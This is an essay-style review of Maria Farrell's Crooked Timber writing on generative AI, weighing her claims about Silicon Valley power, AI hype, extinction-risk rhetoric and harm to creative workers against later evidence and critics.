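# Maria Farrell's Crooked Timber writing on generative AI

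## Maria Farrell and her 2023 post on Silicon Valley

Maria Farrell is an Irish writer on technology policy who contributes to Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics and writers. Most of her criticism of artificial intelligence there is in one long post from 15 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Silicon Valley’s worldview is not just an ideology; it’s a personality disorder*, Farrell (2023) attacked the people who own and run the American technology industry and discussed AI as one of several things they sell.

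Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works and records, called training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that learns from text to predict and produce more text. Farrell uses none of these terms in the post. She uses "AI" to refer to the products, the investment pitch and the predicted superintelligence.

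### Career and book

Farrell came to AI through policy work. She has worked in policy for more than twenty years, according to *Maria Farrell*, her biography on RIPE Labs, the European internet registry's site. Her employers included the World Bank, the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, the Law Society of England and Wales, and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. She now writes and gives talks, and lives in London according to The Conversationalist's *Maria Farrell*. Much of her campaigning has been against state surveillance, which she said in October 2025 she had fought for close to thirty years.

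In April 2024 Farrell and the technologist Robin Berjon proposed in *We Need To Rewild The Internet* that ecologists' methods could revive an internet that a few companies dominate (Farrell and Berjon, 2024). Farrell has since been turning the idea into a book. PublicSpaces' *Maria Farrell*, written for a 2025 conference in Amsterdam, gives the title as *Rewild and Resist*, with a subtitle about using ecology to tame Big Tech and a US release due in 2026. NEXT Conference's *Maria Farrell* gives it as *Rewild the Internet: This is How We Resist Big Tech*, due in the US and the UK in late 2026. The NEXT page is probably the later one, since it mentions her Amsterdam talk as already given, and RIPE Labs uses the same title. In early December 2026 no listing from a publisher or bookseller could be found under either title, so the book is best treated as announced but not yet out. Burns (2026),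 in *Rewilding the Web, Maria’s Version*, reported on an Edinburgh symposium that the essay had inspired. She described Farrell and Berjon as freelancers and did not mention a book.

### Crooked Timber and her posts there

Crooked Timber turned twenty in July 2023. The economist John Quiggin, one of its regulars, credited its survival to a steady intake of new members when he welcomed two of them on Crooked Timber (2025). The blog covers a wide range of subjects. In October 2026, Bertram (2026) shared pictures of a town in the Pyrenees in *Sunday photoblogging*, while other members wrote about the Melbourne mint, the economics of naval power and the state of professional mathematics.

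Farrell is an irregular contributor. In a note for the anniversary she admitted to guilt about posting too seldom and about being "essay-ish and highstrung" when she did. The author archive of Farrell holds fifteen posts between December 2022 and October 2025, and most of them concern books. These are the ones on technology:

- **11 May 2023:** "When crypto meant cryptography", on old campaigns to protect strong encryption and on a thriller by Cory Doctorow.
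- **15 November 2023:** the Silicon Valley post.
- **6 March 2024:** "The Bezzle", on Doctorow's next novel, which goes back to the dot-com boom.
- **19 June 2025:** an open letter to the president of the European Commission, with Douwe Korff and Ian Brown, about the selection of the EU's data protection supervisor.
- **Early October 2025:** a letter to Ireland's justice minister against "chat control", an EU proposal to scan the messages on people's phones.
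- **9 October 2025:** "Delighted to be proved wrong", on Germany's refusal to support that proposal.

Among Farrell's posts in the Crooked Timber archive, AI visibly appears only in the one from 15 November 2023. The archive shows only the opening paragraphs of most posts, so she may mention AI later in another. None of the blog's posts from 30 September to 25 October 2026 carries her byline. The 2023 post is therefore the main text on AI to be found under her name at Crooked Timber.

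She wrote the post for a seminar, Crooked Timber's term for a set of invited essays on one theme. According to the seminar's introduction, centres at Johns Hopkins and Stanford had held a workshop that April on the political ideologies of Silicon Valley. Historians, sociologists, political scientists and others had been reading one another's work on the subject, often without having met. The organisers then invited the attendees and a couple of others to write short pieces. The ten listed contributors write on subjects including AI safety, cryptocurrency and Moore's law.

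Under the introduction, a reader called Bob asked why anyone should care what these men think, when they looked to him like "rich buffoons that got lucky once, or maybe twice". Another reader, Adi, answered that they make technology that affects more people than almost anything else. Farrell's post contains a different answer, that a great many influential people defer to them.

### The ideology, and where AI sits in it

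The post has four numbered parts. The first opens with the slogan "Libertarianism for me. Feudalism for thee." Farrell means that the industry's leaders want freedom from law, tax and competition for themselves, and dependence for everyone else. She expands on this in fourteen bullet points, whose subjects include surveillance, monopoly, the destruction of organised labour, hostility to journalism and friendship with foreign autocrats. AI appears in the eighth, as one of a series of "bullshit dark utopias" that also includes cryptocurrencies, Facebook's Metaverse and Mars.

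After the list, Farrell describes how the power works, in paragraphs that are the most useful part of the post for anyone who wants to check it. One describes a business cycle in which investors buy their way into a new market and flood it with capital until competitors leave. They then use their dominance to push down pay and working conditions, raise prices and keep the surplus. Another describes how companies avoid tax, public services decay, and the companies take over what remains. Her example is health data in Britain, where she says the government had tailored a public tender to Palantir, the data company that Peter Thiel co-founded. In a third, she says the industry prizes "disruption" in the boardroom but crushes it in the warehouse, and doesn't tolerate it from people who strike or protest against pipelines.

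Farrell mentions AI again briefly in her account of the business cycle, as a technology that damages labour in the way that crypto damages trusted institutions. Her longest discussion of AI follows, in three paragraphs on the industry's worship of "intelligence", where she argues that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people the technology already harms. The other three parts mention AI only in a footnote about the UK's AI summit, and she names no chatbot or model anywhere. Her account of power uses AI as one example and would be almost unchanged without it.

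### From personality to remedies

At the end of the first part, Farrell withdraws her own framing and writes that if you look straight at the leaders, you realise that their core beliefs "aren't an ideology. They're a personality disorder." She doesn't explain why the first description fails, but her fourteen points suggest that it's because the beliefs don't form a consistent doctrine. Someone who believed in liberty or disruption as a principle would extend it to warehouse workers, and she thinks these men never do. So she looks to their character for what connects the beliefs.

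Most of the second part is insult and personal anecdote, but it contains one real argument, about the body. Farrell starts from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rich, healthy white men have ended up with the best places. Sick, disabled, poor or Black people have far more reason to want to escape their bodies and their society. Yet she observes that the lucky ones are the keenest to escape, into longer lives, machines or space. She concludes that they cannot accept something about being human, and that they need enormous wealth to pay for their escape.

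The third part turns to the people around the founders, whom she calls "the sensibles": fund managers, newspaper editors, professors and think-tankers on industry money, NGO leaders, politicians and their advisers. She says the founders are "nothing special" individually, and that the regard of moderately powerful people who get very little back for it keeps them out of reach. Her evidence comes from her own reading of the *Financial Times*, which she takes on paper six days a week. She complains that its business coverage of Twitter in 2023 left out nearly all of Elon Musk's politics. A commenter, Cheryl Rofer, objected that many people on the list are hardly "sensibles", because they share the Silicon Valley worldview. The objection matters for what follows because people who defer out of habit or timidity may stop when a colleague does, but those who agree with the founders or benefit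 from the arrangement have no reason to.

Farrell addresses the last part to those same moderately powerful men. She is tired, she writes, and would rather build things than criticise what others have built. (She made the same complaint in October 2025, after the chat control fight, when she wondered what campaigners might have made with the years they had spent saying no.) She then passes on what critics like her have learned:

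- **Social licence:** public tolerance of the companies has become a "provisional permit", which each new outrage or law puts at risk.
- **Competition law:** the more the companies concentrate, the more they collide with competition authorities, who have begun to take a broader view of economic harm and could cooperate across the Atlantic.
- **Criminal law:** regulators and prosecutors resist treating the leaders' conduct as possible crime, but doing so brings systematic harm into focus.
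- **Security clearance:** some billionaires hold defence contracts that depend on clearances, and she thinks their behaviour plainly breaks the conditions.

She adds that the leaders often back down because they are thin-skinned, and warns readers to watch for them doing the same thing again later, more quietly. Her suggestions are not specific to AI, and she proposes nothing about training data, testing models or liability for what they produce. The suggestions all depend on officials and editors choosing to act. She thinks this begins when one moderately powerful person steps forward and emboldens the rest, which she describes as "not a lot, but it's a start."

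### A polemic, and what its diagnosis can carry

The post is openly a polemic, and Farrell asserts far more than she documents. The only sources she names are a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to *Rolling Stone*, two columns by John Naughton of the *Observer*, and her newspaper. Most of the early commenters praised it, but the seventh, Jan Wiklund, fairly asked for links to examples and said that without them "I can't make anything of it". A reader could look up some of her claims, such as whether a government shaped a tender for one bidder, but nobody can check her claims about what the founders fear or envy. She makes both kinds of claim in the same tone, and a reader who doesn't already agree has no way to tell them apart.

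A later commenter, KT2, did supply links, including one to a report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Civitai, a platform for sharing AI image models that people used to make sexual pictures of real women and men without their consent. This example, which came from KT2 and not Farrell, is the most concrete case of harm from generative AI on the page.

Farrell's way of arguing is at least partly deliberate. When she published her letter to the Irish minister in 2025, she explained that she now rarely uses arguments of principle, because few justice ministers have any principles, and instead tries to make them imagine being on the receiving end. In the 2023 post, she similarly tries to make readers embarrassed to admire these men. Her claim about their personalities helps, because an ideology can sound grander than a disorder.

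The claim is weaker as an explanation. A personality disorder is a clinical diagnosis, and the American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined. Farrell is working from press reports about a handful of famous men. Kevin L, a commenter who had spent more than twenty years in Silicon Valley, replied that such people exist there but are a minority, and that the best-known of them "are not typical of anything". Farrell could answer that she is writing about the leaders and not the workforce, but her title refers to Silicon Valley's worldview.

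A harder question is whether wealth caused these men's character flaws or the reverse. Another commenter, Psychoceramicist, argued that great wealth corrupts almost everyone and that academics have the same ambition and resentment but lack the billions. Farrell partly agrees. She writes that these men stopped growing up emotionally when they made their first hundred million, which makes the money the cause. In the third part she calls each of them an interchangeable product of Californian capitalism. If that is right, different founders would have behaved in much the same way, and their characters explain rather little. Phil H, who noticed that she calls them both "terrible, terrible people" and "nothing special", concluded that the cure is better regulation, not better people. Farrell's own remedies are consistent with this, since they include competition law, which applies to a company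 whatever its owner is like.

Character is relevant in two places. A security clearance depends on an individual's conduct and connections, so one man's behaviour is evidence there. Her claim that the leaders retreat under pressure and then try again quietly is a prediction that could be tested against a record of past disputes, though she doesn't provide one. But the founders' personalities can't show whether AI does what they say it does, or whether the dangers they warn of are real.

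## The claim that AI is sold through hype and distant dangers

Farrell makes two arguments about AI that don't depend on anyone's character. One is about how the industry sells the technology, and the other is about why it talks so much about human extinction.

### The hype cycle

A hype cycle is a wave of inflated claims that draws money and attention to a technology before anyone knows its results. In Farrell's account, the industry's leaders present one technology as a "universal, structural" game-changer, so that no business feels free to ignore it. Money comes in and the companies grow. The insiders then cash out before most buyers find out that the technology "simply doesn't work as they were told", so the scheme depends on speed. Farrell says the cycles are accelerating.

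The other items on her list of dark utopias are cryptocurrencies, Mars and the Metaverse, the virtual world after which Facebook renamed itself Meta. Like AI, they let their promoters excite investors, dazzle politicians and persuade everyone else that no other future is available, even if the promises never come true. They have little in common with AI as engineering, and she doesn't claim otherwise.

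The argument contains three claims that need different evidence: AI works less well than its sellers say, the gains go to a few people, and AI damages labour. It's not obvious how AI can both disappoint its buyers and damage labour, since software that can't do a translator's job seems unlikely to take that job away.

The best reply is that employers act on what they expect. A firm that believes the pitch can cancel a graduate intake or freeze pay long before it finds out that the software needs constant correction, and the graduates can't recover the lost year. Farrell's wording fits this reading, since she says the damage to labour happens "along the way". But the reply only explains temporary damage, because employers should start hiring again once they learn that the promise was false.

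### What AI can do in 2026, and what it earns

Farrell's position on whether the technology works is out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge made the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accepted it.

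Hype depends on buyers being unable to check the claims, but here dozens of people compiled the code themselves and didn't have to take Anthropic's word. Torres (2026) pointed out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks don't explain the proof. Mathematicians may need years to understand it. That is a problem for mathematics, but it doesn't support the idea that the technology is empty.

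The timing would have interested Farrell. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, and that Alpöge admitted the timing was bad but denied a commercial motive. Torres quotes Alpöge as saying that the date was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Alpöge had discussed with the company's leadership. The proof is correct even if someone chose the date to please investors.

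Most buyers want software that gets ordinary things right every time, and on this the evidence is more favorable to Farrell. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up in long tasks. If each of twenty steps has an independent 97% chance of success, the whole job finishes without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

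The 86% isn't an estimate of how often AI succeeds at work, because the Google researchers deliberately built the test from simple questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Even so, a customer who has seen one good demonstration could easily expect more consistency than they will get.

Farrell's phrase about technology that doesn't work "as they were told" is therefore still true in a modest sense, because AI can be less reliable than its sales pitch promises. But listing AI with Mars implies that the pitch has almost no substance, which was plainly wrong by late 2026.

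Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this was twelve times the figure for a year earlier and more than the company took in during the first half of 2026. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something useless, though some may be overpaying or buying because they're afraid of being left behind.

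Anthropic also returned to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Nolan reported that growth had slowed too. The loss is compatible with another part of Farrell's account, in which investors flood a market with capital and raise prices once competitors have gone. One quarter's results can't show whether the price rises will follow.

So the comparison with cryptocurrency fails as a claim about usefulness. Most people who hold a cryptocurrency profit only if someone later pays more for it, while Anthropic's customers pay for work they can use the same day. The comparison could still turn out to be right about the finances, because investors can lose fortunes on a useful technology, as they did on British railways in the 1840s.

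These figures don't show whether the gains go to a few. That would require knowing who owns the shares, who has sold them and at what price, and how much of the benefit reaches customers. The stock market listing lets insiders eventually sell their shares, but it doesn't show that they have left anyone else with a worthless asset.

### Critics who think hype is the wrong target

Some critics who are as hostile to AI companies as Farrell think that talking about hype is a mistake. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, made this case in 2025 in *Deflating “Hype” Won't Save Us*. They say that hype is a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling AI hype is a claim about whether it works. They don't deny that the industry exaggerates, but they argue that nearly all the harm would continue if the exaggeration stopped, because the harm comes from what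 powerful people use AI for.

Blix and Glimmer's account of wages answers the puzzle about labour better than anything in Farrell's post. For an employer, it may be enough that software is much cheaper than a worker and only somewhat worse, like flat-pack furniture, and the mere possibility of replacement weakens the worker's position in pay negotiations. On this view, low wages can outlast the hype because the employer who accepts lower quality hasn't made a mistake. Farrell's version will look better if disappointed employers are rehiring at the old rates in a few years, and Blix and Glimmer's will if employers have settled for cheap, mediocre work. Neither piece includes wage data, and in the version Liberal Currents published, Blix and Glimmer say only that cheap AI-assisted services "will likely depress wages".

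Blix and Glimmer also give the political example of the US State Department, which has used AI to search for foreign students whose speech it dislikes and to cancel their visas. A system that flags the wrong people has failed technically, but it frightens everyone who might be next, and Blix and Glimmer think this fear is part of the purpose. A critic who complains about the error rate is asking for a system that does the same thing more accurately.

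Farrell spends most of her post on who holds power and at whose expense, which is what Blix and Glimmer want critics to do. Their objection applies to the part where she says the technology doesn't work, and she could drop that part without losing much. Their own description of the technology is also out of date. They say AI models are incapable "by design" of producing anything but bullshit, meaning text with no commitment to truth, which is hard to reconcile with a model producing a machine-checked proof. But their argument about wages is at least as strong if AI is good.

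### Extinction as a change of subject

The second argument concerns existential risk, here the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Farrell was far from alone in objecting to talk of this risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The British government had also just held a summit on AI safety.

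Farrell says the AI industry admires "intelligence", by which it means mathematical and engineering ability. To people who value that ability above everything, a machine with more of it looks like the greatest possible threat. A fight for market share can then look like a struggle to save humanity. Attention also shifts from the biased systems that she says hurt people every day to a far future in which a super-brain might turn everyone into paper-clips. The harms that count become "not harms, but risks", and because nobody has experienced them yet, the people building the machines seem like the obvious experts.

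Farrell then divides the people who talk this way into two groups. The founders use extinction scenarios to "lock in control and economic dominance". The true believers, whom she identifies with longtermism, take the scenarios literally. She says some of them speculate about which AI researchers to assassinate, and others debate how few survivors could repopulate the earth after a nuclear war fought to prevent superintelligence. She names nobody and gives no source for either accusation. She enjoys the irony that some people who believed the founders' story see the founders as the danger.

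"Longtermism" is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Farrell uses the word for almost anyone who fears that AI will kill everybody, but it is the wrong name for many of them. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody within their children's lifetimes doesn't need a theory about distant generations to be worried.

Her division also limits her argument. If the believers are sincere, a commercial motive can't explain why they believe, and she has to show in some other way that they're wrong. She makes her opinion clear by writing of the "alleged" threat and of "drummed up" scenarios, but she never examines a reason for thinking that AI might escape human control.

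### Hinton on Gebru

The only evidence Farrell names is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, about Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of AI systems. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. PBS SoCal's *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias* notes that Google says she resigned. Farrell writes that Hinton, when confronted about his silence on her departure, told *Rolling Stone* that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

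Hinton said this to Jake Tapper in a CNN (2023) interview on 2 May, just after leaving Google. Farrell reports the substance correctly. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had supported whistleblowers such as Gebru more. Hinton replied that "their concerns" were rather different from his own, and added that it was easier to speak out after leaving the company.

The exchange supports Farrell in one respect, because Hinton was asked about supporting colleagues and responded by ranking dangers. Human extinction would be worse than a biased system, but that was no reason to stay quiet about the bias. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team and lost her job there after Gebru's departure, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2023). She called it a privilege that Hinton could skip over the discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography already hurting people.

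Farrell left out a line from the same interview that would have supported her case better. When CNN asked whether the technology companies, with their money and power, could be part of the solution, Hinton said that no one was more likely than these companies to work out "how to keep this under control". Farrell accuses the industry of wanting everyone to think something very close to this. But Hinton also called for an agreement between the United States and China, and compared an AI takeover to a nuclear war that everybody loses. That argument rests on the interests of people alive now, so he is a poor example of longtermism.

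### Whether the warnings distract

Farrell says longtermism "grabs attention back" from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim in three survey experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

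The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants thought those harms more likely than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. In one result consistent with Farrell's claim, participants in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

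*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts. A survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a minister with one bill to pass, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. Farrell's complaint is largely about people who make such choices, so a forum post called *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

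If the founders did intend to capture the public's attention this way, they chose a weak method. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people for long. Its tests on 1,063 respondents supported messages about nearer harms, such as lost work and damage to mental health. If the warnings distract anyone, it is probably officials, funders and editors, and nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on them.

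### Motive and truth

Even if Farrell is right about the founders' motives, the danger could still be real. Flood insurers profit from the fear of floods, but floods do happen. The progress of 2026 also makes it harder to dismiss the danger by saying that AI doesn't really work, although an AI that can prove a theorem is still far from being able to take over the world.

Motive does matter when the public has to rely on somebody's word. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model, so they have good reason to discount what its owners say about it and to look for witnesses who gain less from the warning. Several came forward in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October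 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left that company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

People who resign can be mistaken, since resigning shows only that they are sincere. But Coxon's warning doesn't help sell AI in the way Farrell thinks such warnings do. Coxon treats extinction as a real danger and a reason to trust the people building AI less.

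## The claim that AI harms creative work and shared information

Farrell is more interested in present harms than in extinction, and one of those harms is the damage to people who write, draw, compose and report. In the tenth of her fourteen bullet points, she accuses Silicon Valley of denigrating human creativity, "beginning with writers, artists and musicians", and of systematically destroying "their ability to earn a living and suggest alternatives". In the twelfth, she accuses it of gutting independent media. She later says it is destroying "our information systems", and in an aside she asks readers to think how many people in corporate PR used to be journalists.

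None of these sentences mentions AI. They are charges against an industry that had been taking newspapers' advertising for about twenty years before ChatGPT. Many readers in November 2023 probably thought of AI anyway, since Hollywood's writers had ended a long strike that September with a contract that limited its use. But Farrell didn't make the connection, and her post doesn't discuss training data or an information commons (knowledge and culture that many people make and anyone may draw on). No other post or talk in which she makes that argument has turned up, so applying her ideas about the internet to AI training is an inference.

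### Plantations and forests

Those ideas first appear at Crooked Timber in *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (Farrell, 2022), posted on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT came out. Farrell objects to technology firms calling their products ecosystems. She would call them plantations, because one owner designs everything, grows a single crop (in Google's case, data for advertising) and keeps the proceeds. In a real ecosystem, value comes from the relations between species and stays there. When wolves returned to Yellowstone, the elk moved around more and ate less willow, so beavers had wood for dams and the rivers held more fish. On a platform, the data and money flow out to the owner, which Farrell calls "simply a subtraction".

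Two passages in the post apply to AI, although she wrote them about Google, Amazon and Facebook. In the first, she compares online disinformation to the algae that spread when fertiliser runs off into rivers and use up the oxygen that other species need. She borrows a remedy from environmental law, which is to make polluters pay the costs they have pushed onto everyone else. In the second, she lists some places where value still circulates online, including the credit for the photograph at the top of her post. A credit gives the photographer a small return for the work and takes almost no effort to include, but chatbots often leave credits out.

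Farrell and Berjon developed the argument in *Noema* in April 2024. They begin with officials in Prussia and Saxony who, in the late 18th century, replaced mixed forests with straight rows of a single species. The first harvest made fortunes, but that crop had used up soil that the old forest had taken millennia to build. Later plantings were so weak that storms, insects and disease destroyed them. Farrell and Berjon think the internet's boom in the 2010s may have been a similar one-off harvest. By April 2024 Google handled 84% of the world's searches, and Google and Apple had almost 85% of the browser market.

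Concentration also makes a network fragile in ways that are hard to see beforehand. The phone company WorldCom had spread its traffic over several fibre networks in case one failed, but they all ran through the same railway tunnel in Baltimore. When a freight train caught fire there in 2001, internet traffic slowed across the United States.

For Farrell and Berjon, rewilding means restoring the conditions in which many kinds of service can grow, without deciding in advance what they will be. They want governments to break up search and social media companies, require services to work with one another, and pay for public research. They also propose a levy on search engines to fund browsers and other infrastructure that Google now subsidises. As a warning, they cite a rewilded reserve in the Netherlands where cattle and ponies starved because it was too small and cut off from other land. A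 few worthy alternatives surrounded by monopolies could fail in the same way.

AI is a minor topic here. "AI companies" appear in a list of markets that need more diversity, and Farrell and Berjon welcome American competition officials' interest in who controls the chips, computing capacity and datasets. They don't discuss whose work is in the datasets. They even approve of some scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites, when they praise Cory Doctorow's idea of "competitive compatibility", in which newcomers use "bots, scraping and other permissionless tactics" to build things that work with a dominant company's products. So Farrell can't consistently condemn AI training just because nobody gave permission. Her objection would have to depend on who gains power from the copying and what they give back.

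### How copying could be enclosure

Enclosure means turning a shared resource into private property, as landowners did when they fenced common land. In a talk transcribed in Conffab's *Rewilding the Internet*, Farrell describes how German lords fenced peasants out of forests where they had hunted and gathered medicines. The analogy doesn't fit AI well, because the peasants lost the forest, whereas Wikipedia remains available after a company copies it.

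Generative AI can take away the support that creative work and shared information depend on. Molly White's 2025 essay on open knowledge and AI, *Wait, not like that*, explains how this can happen to Wikipedia, which finds its editors and donors among its readers. If a chatbot gives people the same facts without naming the source, they have no reason to visit the site, and they never see the edit button or the appeal for money. Meanwhile, AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect the pages, load the servers and take up engineers' time. A newspaper that lives on advertising or an illustrator who lives on commissions can also lose support this way, and may then have no money to produce new work, even though their old work is intact.

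Farrell comes close to making this point in her talk when she says that social media platforms hide posts with outside links and so keep "starving the media of links, of advertising, of attention". An AI answer that replaces a visit to a publisher's site has the same effect.

The comparison with enclosure also applies to licences. Many free projects let anyone reuse their material on condition that the result stays free on the same terms. The summary of *AI, the commons and the limits of copyright*, a 2023 Blender Conference talk, describes how such licences used to protect shared work from appropriation and how AI training is breaking that arrangement. A company can train a model on freely licensed work and then charge for access to it. This resembles enclosure more closely, since the people who made the material have to pay to use the model trained on it. The comparison is weaker for models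 that anyone may download, although releasing a model for free still doesn't help cover Wikipedia's server costs.

No one knows how much the companies owe. In *Is it okay*, the novelist Robin Sloan estimates that the written record accounts for close to 90% of a language model's value, but would accept half. Either share would be a huge sum, but dividing it among individual authors would leave each with very little. That favours something like Farrell and Berjon's levy, with the money going to libraries, newsrooms and free projects, over millions of negligible payments to individuals.

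### The case against walls

White is as angry with the AI companies as Farrell is with Silicon Valley, but she thinks that the natural response, to stop sharing work freely, would destroy the commons. People who once gave their work away are choosing stricter licences, putting up paywalls and registration forms, or no longer publishing. White argues that stricter licences don't work, because the companies already train on books and articles with all rights reserved. Barriers to access mostly stop people, since a paywall keeps out those who can't pay and a puzzle designed to block bots also blocks some disabled readers. White doesn't mind if a child learns how carbon dioxide traps heat from a chatbot and never opens Wikipedia, as long as Wikipedia survives.

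Many websites are already restricting crawlers. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* summarises a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. More than 28% of the most actively maintained and critical sources had come to use robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, to forbid all crawling. A year earlier, almost none had restricted AI training. Longpre and colleagues expect the restrictions to hurt small companies and researchers most, because they can't afford licences. Open Future adds that search and web archives will suffer too. These effects would work against Farrell's aims of more competitors and more open research.

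Farrell has a good reply, because she has never asked for walls. She objects to concentrated power, which is also why asking the companies politely won't work. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly over its use of news to train its chatbot Bard. Until at least September 2023, a publisher that wanted to stay out of Bard had to block Google from indexing its pages, which also removed them from Google Search. Few publishers can accept that when one company handles most searches. A right to refuse is of little use in such a market, and competition law might do more for publishers than a better licence would.

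White also wants compulsion. She would make AI companies use paid channels such as Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells high-volume access to Wikipedia's data, and she suggests collective bargaining modeled on trade unions. Vincent, who writes about the economics of data, likewise advises the people who create it not to bargain alone. *Enclosure* (inkdroid, 2026), a blog post, quotes a proposal for paid access and levies based on use, which is close to what Farrell and Berjon suggested for search. White and Farrell differ little on remedies.

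American competition law generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, so freelance writers who agree on a minimum price can be accused of running a cartel. Competition law is Farrell's favourite tool, but it would need an exception for the people she wants to protect.

### Whether artists can still earn a living

In *Does AI threaten the future of human creativity?*, published six months before Farrell's post, her fellow blogger Chris Bertram (2023) took a calmer view. He accepted that AI might make it even harder to earn a living from art. Companies were already replacing voice actors with clones of the actors' voices, and he had heard that translators were being reduced to correcting machine output, which was almost as much work for less money. But he thought people would keep making things because they care about the making as well as the result. Photography took over some of drawing's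 practical uses without stopping anyone from drawing. An AI model may produce a good picture of an object, but it can't look closely at the object for someone.

Bertram borrows Marx's contrast between Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm makes silk, and a hack in Leipzig who turned out books for a publisher. Bertram says writers like Milton will go on writing and the hacks won't. He is probably right about writers like Milton, but his argument doesn't answer Farrell's, which is about livelihoods. Milton came from a family with money. If only people like that can afford to write, there will still be plenty of writing, but it will come from a narrower group. Farrell is complaining about this kind of loss when she refers to the ability to "suggest alternatives".

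Kevin Lawrence, one of Bertram's commenters, pointed out that many people write mediocre copy for corporate websites and brochures, and that most customers are happy with it. Mike Furlan, another commenter, added that some of those writers might have become F. Scott Fitzgerald, and that AI removes the first rung of the ladder. Bertram hoped that AI might free everyone to write and paint, but he and Farrell agree that it won't if people end up "catering to the whims of Jeff and Elon instead".

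The evidence on earnings supports a milder version of Farrell's charge. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) has reported, without giving figures, that job opportunities have already changed significantly for audiobook narrators, ghost writers and translators. Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef give figures for freelancers in *Is generative AI a job killer? Evidence from the freelance market* (2025). They used records from a large online marketplace to compare freelancers in occupations exposed to AI, such as copy-editing and graphic design, with those in less exposed ones, before and after the new AI tools appeared in 2022. In the exposed group, contracts fell by about 2% and earnings by about 5%. Experienced freelancers who charged more for better work were not protected and may even have lost more.

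The comparison group makes this fairly good evidence that AI caused the loss, and the result for experienced freelancers counts against the idea that AI will hurt only mediocre ones. But a 5% drop is far from destroying anyone's ability to earn a living. The study measured short-term effects of tools far weaker than those of 2026, so the losses could have grown since. It also covers only one marketplace and provides little evidence about novelists or musicians.

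Falling web traffic and stagnant book sales were already hurting freelance writers when ChatGPT appeared, according to an *n+1* essay quoted in beSpacific's *Large Language Muddle*. This weakens the case against AI but not Farrell's broader case against the technology industry, which she also blames for much of the earlier decline. Many writers seem to share her priorities. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found that creative writers were more concerned about imbalances of power than about the technology itself.

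### Readers who no longer visit

The evidence that AI is drawing people away from shared sources is stronger. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025 and published the results that July as *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source linked in the summary itself in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Some of the gap may come from the kind of search, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a sentence or two can answer. Even so, the 1% figure suggests that adding links to summaries may not be enough to send readers back to the sources.

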